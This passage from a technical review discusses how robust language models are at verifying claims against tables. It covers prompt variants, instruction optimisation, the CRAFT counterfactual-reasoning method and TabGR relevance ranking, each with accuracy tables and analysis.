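| Unedited worked examples | 72.18 | 64.18 | 64.27 | 59.07 |
| Long descriptions of edits, fewer examples | 68.76 | 61.10 | 62.53 | 57.33 |
| Short descriptions of edits, more examples | 72.52 | 63.74 | 65.67 | 59.93 |

Adding examples helped more than lengthening the descriptions. Most of the benefit probably came from the worked reasoning, since the prompt that never mentioned edits did about as well as the better of the two prompts that mentioned them. GPT-3.5 still lost 8 points on edited hypotheses when given the unedited examples, compared with 12 when given only the task description.

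Prompts about a single kind of edit gave GPT-3.5 its best and some of its worst results. A prompt about typing errors raised its average on edited hypotheses to 67.1 percent, only a point below its accuracy on the originals. The prompt also helped with changed numbers and locations. One reason may be that its description of typing errors also covers numbers, with an instruction to correct misspelled words but leave a replaced number alone. If the prompt made the model answer "entailed" less often, that would also improve results on those two sets.

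The prompts about numbers and locations, by contrast, slightly lowered accuracy on their own sets. The location prompt may have confused the model because it recommended checking maps and official websites, while another part prohibited using outside information.

Unlike most work on prompting, this study measured performance under perturbation, but it reports average accuracy rather than pair accuracy. All these models are now several generations old.

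### Optimised instructions

Researchers can also let a program write the prompt. In instruction optimisation, a language model proposes new instructions, a program scores them on training examples, and the best ones survive. The model's weights stay the same. Du, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification*, applied this to four ways of reaching a verdict:

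- **Direct prediction** gives the verdict straight away.
- **Chain of thought** writes out the reasoning first.
- **ReAct** alternates reasoning with database queries written in SQL.
- **CodeAct** writes and runs Python code.

They started with the one-sentence instruction "Verify the given claim against the provided table data" and optimised it on 100 examples from TabFact, SciTab and PubHealthTab. They used a fourth dataset, MMSci, which contains claims about scientific tables, only for testing. They compared three optimisers. COPRO repeatedly rewrites the best instructions found so far. MiPROv2 also uses information about the task and searches more efficiently. SIMBA finds examples on which the model's answers vary, compares the model's successes with its failures, and adds rules to the instruction.

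The table shows Qwen3-32B's percentage accuracy before and after optimisation. The optimised results use MiPROv2 for chain of thought, which it improved most consistently, and SIMBA for the other three methods.

| Method | PubHealthTab | SciTab | TabFact | MMSci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 84.4 → 85.6 | 52.9 → 52.7 | 64.1 → 67.6 | 68.2 → 70.6 |
| Chain of thought | 88.3 → 87.2 | 66.4 → 68.8 | 84.5 → 86.9 | 86.5 → 87.7 |
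| ReAct | 87.8 → 90.6 | 61.5 → 66.2 | 86.4 → 86.1 | 87.5 → 85.9 |
| CodeAct | 85.6 → 85.6 | 58.0 → 69.2 | 85.9 → 85.4 | 87.5 → 86.5 |

On TabFact, reasoning before answering added 20 points, and optimising the wording of the instruction added only another 2.4. The PubHealthTab test set has only 180 claims, so a one-point change there is about two claims. GPT-4o was stronger to begin with and gained less. On a sample of 400 TabFact claims, its accuracy with ReAct rose from 90.0 to 91.0 percent.

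The gain for direct prediction on TabFact came with a large shift between verdicts. These accuracies, in percent, follow from the counts that Du and colleagues report:

| TabFact claims | Before SIMBA | After SIMBA |
|---|---|---|
| True | 89.9 | 68.3 |
| False | 38.3 | 66.9 |
| All | 64.1 | 67.6 |

Before optimisation, the model labelled nearly three quarters of claims true. Optimisation corrected that bias, and the model then judged 1,232 more false claims correctly but 929 fewer true ones. A perturbation test that only made true claims false would probably show a large improvement, and one that made false claims true would probably show a loss.

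Du and colleagues link the improvement to a new rule to check words that indicate order, such as "first" and "second". Accuracy on false claims rose by 31.6 points when the claim contained such a word and by 28.0 points when it didn't, so the rule can explain only a small part of the change. The rule also appears to come from one training example, since it refers to the first or second alternative treatment for a medical condition.

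Optimisation also changed tool use. On SciTab, SIMBA cut the rate at which the ReAct agent called its SQL tool from 90 to 35.4 percent, while accuracy rose by almost five points. One of SIMBA's new rules was to finish without a query if the table explicitly contained the answer. This avoided failed queries, but it may have made the verdicts more sensitive to row and column order, which doesn't affect a query that selects a column by name.

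Code can also introduce errors, because the model often copied table cells into variables by hand when writing CodeAct programs and made mistakes in the process. Such a program is reliable only if the model reads the table correctly.

None of these experiments altered the tables or claims. The closest test varied the starting instruction. With chain of thought and no optimisation, Qwen3-32B scored between 83.5 and 85.9 percent on TabFact with an empty instruction, a paraphrase, the original sentence or a more detailed version. This suggests that average accuracy is fairly stable when the task is reworded, but it does not show whether accuracy is stable when the evidence changes.

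### Reasoning about a claim and its opposite

CRAFT, which Pan and colleagues published in June 2026, makes a model reason about a reversed version of each claim as well as the original. They call the reversed version counterfactual, but the table itself stays the same. The method has four steps:

1. **Rewrite.** For question answering, the model turns the question and a possible answer into a statement. A TabFact claim is already a statement, so it needs no rewriting.
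2. **Reverse.** The model uses templates to write several reversed statements. "At least 2 hours", for instance, becomes "less than 2 hours". It also writes a short SQL query for each one, and CRAFT keeps the statement whose query adds the most new operations to those needed for the original.
3. **Extract.** The model reasons about both statements separately, discards evidence that is inconsistent with the table, and uses what is left on each side to propose an answer to the original claim.
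4. **Rethink.** If the two answers agree, CRAFT returns that answer. If they differ, the model scores how well each is supported by its own evidence, from −1 to 1. When the scores are close, it tests each answer against the other side's evidence.

The next table shows TabFact accuracy in percent. Table-Critic, the strongest baseline on average, has a model criticise and revise its own reasoning. Pan and colleagues built CRAFT inside Table-Critic.

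| Model | Plain prompting | Table-Critic | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 91.8 | 93.3 | 94.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85.6 | 92.9 | 93.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.4 | 92.1 | 94.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 94.7 | 95.5 | 96.2 |

CRAFT's average lead over Table-Critic was 1.1 points, but its extra reasoning raised token use on TabFact to between 1.7 and 2.7 times Table-Critic's, depending on how often the model checked its answers. These figures weight output tokens more heavily than input tokens.

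The ablations, which remove parts of CRAFT, show where its gain comes from. With Llama-3.3-70B, reasoning from the original claim alone scored 92.1 percent, and reasoning from the reversed claim alone scored 91.9 percent. At least one of the two answers was right for 96.1 percent of claims. Assuming every answer was "true" or "false", both were right on about 88 percent of claims and they disagreed on about 8 percent. On that assumption, CRAFT's final score of 94.1 percent means it settled about three quarters of the disagreements correctly.

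CRAFT depended on its rules for settling disagreements. When Pan and colleagues replaced this last step with a simple prompt to the model, accuracy fell to 91.7 percent. By the same calculation, the model then picked the right side in slightly under half of the disagreements, no better than chance. Extra sampling doesn't explain the gain, since CRAFT scored 1.0 point higher than the better of two methods that took a vote among three ordinary answers.

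The reversed claim resembles a label-flipping perturbation. When the two paths disagree, the model's reasoning is inconsistent, and CRAFT uses that inconsistency to improve its answer to the original claim. This doesn't show that its verdict would change correctly if someone edited the claim or the table. Pan and colleagues call the method robust because it performed well across several models and table sizes, but they didn't test it on perturbed examples.

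### Ranking facts by relevance instead of position

CRAFT may not be stable when a table is reordered. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linearization*, shuffled the rows and columns of WikiTableQuestions three times and found that Table-Critic's accuracy varied with each shuffle. Their experiment tested question answering rather than inference, and CRAFT's second line of reasoning might reduce the variation, but nobody has published a test of CRAFT on reordered tables.

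Their own method, TabGR, breaks a table into facts that each consist of a row, a header and a value. It then puts the most relevant facts first, wherever they stood in the table. For the claim that Belfast handled fewer than 100,000 passengers, the cell "Belfast" gets a high starting score because it appears in the claim, and every cell in the passenger column gets a smaller one. The scores then spread between cells that share a row or a column:

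new score = α × starting score + (1 − α) × score received from connected cells

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the starting scores count. The cell with 92,502 passengers shares a row with "Belfast" and belongs to the relevant column, so it should rise towards the top. After 20 rounds, a language model reasons over the ranked facts. TabGR keeps the table's original order if the question depends on it.

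Wang and colleagues report that TabGR lost only marginal accuracy when they shuffled tables from WikiTableQuestions and TabFact. This is direct evidence that its average accuracy stays stable in both question answering and inference. TableFormer provides a stronger guarantee that shuffling will not change any verdict. TabGR can't guarantee this because it relies on a language model to choose relevant columns and values, and those choices may still vary with the layout. Shuffling also doesn't change any facts, so these tests can't show whether TabGR would change its verdict when the Belfast figure changes.
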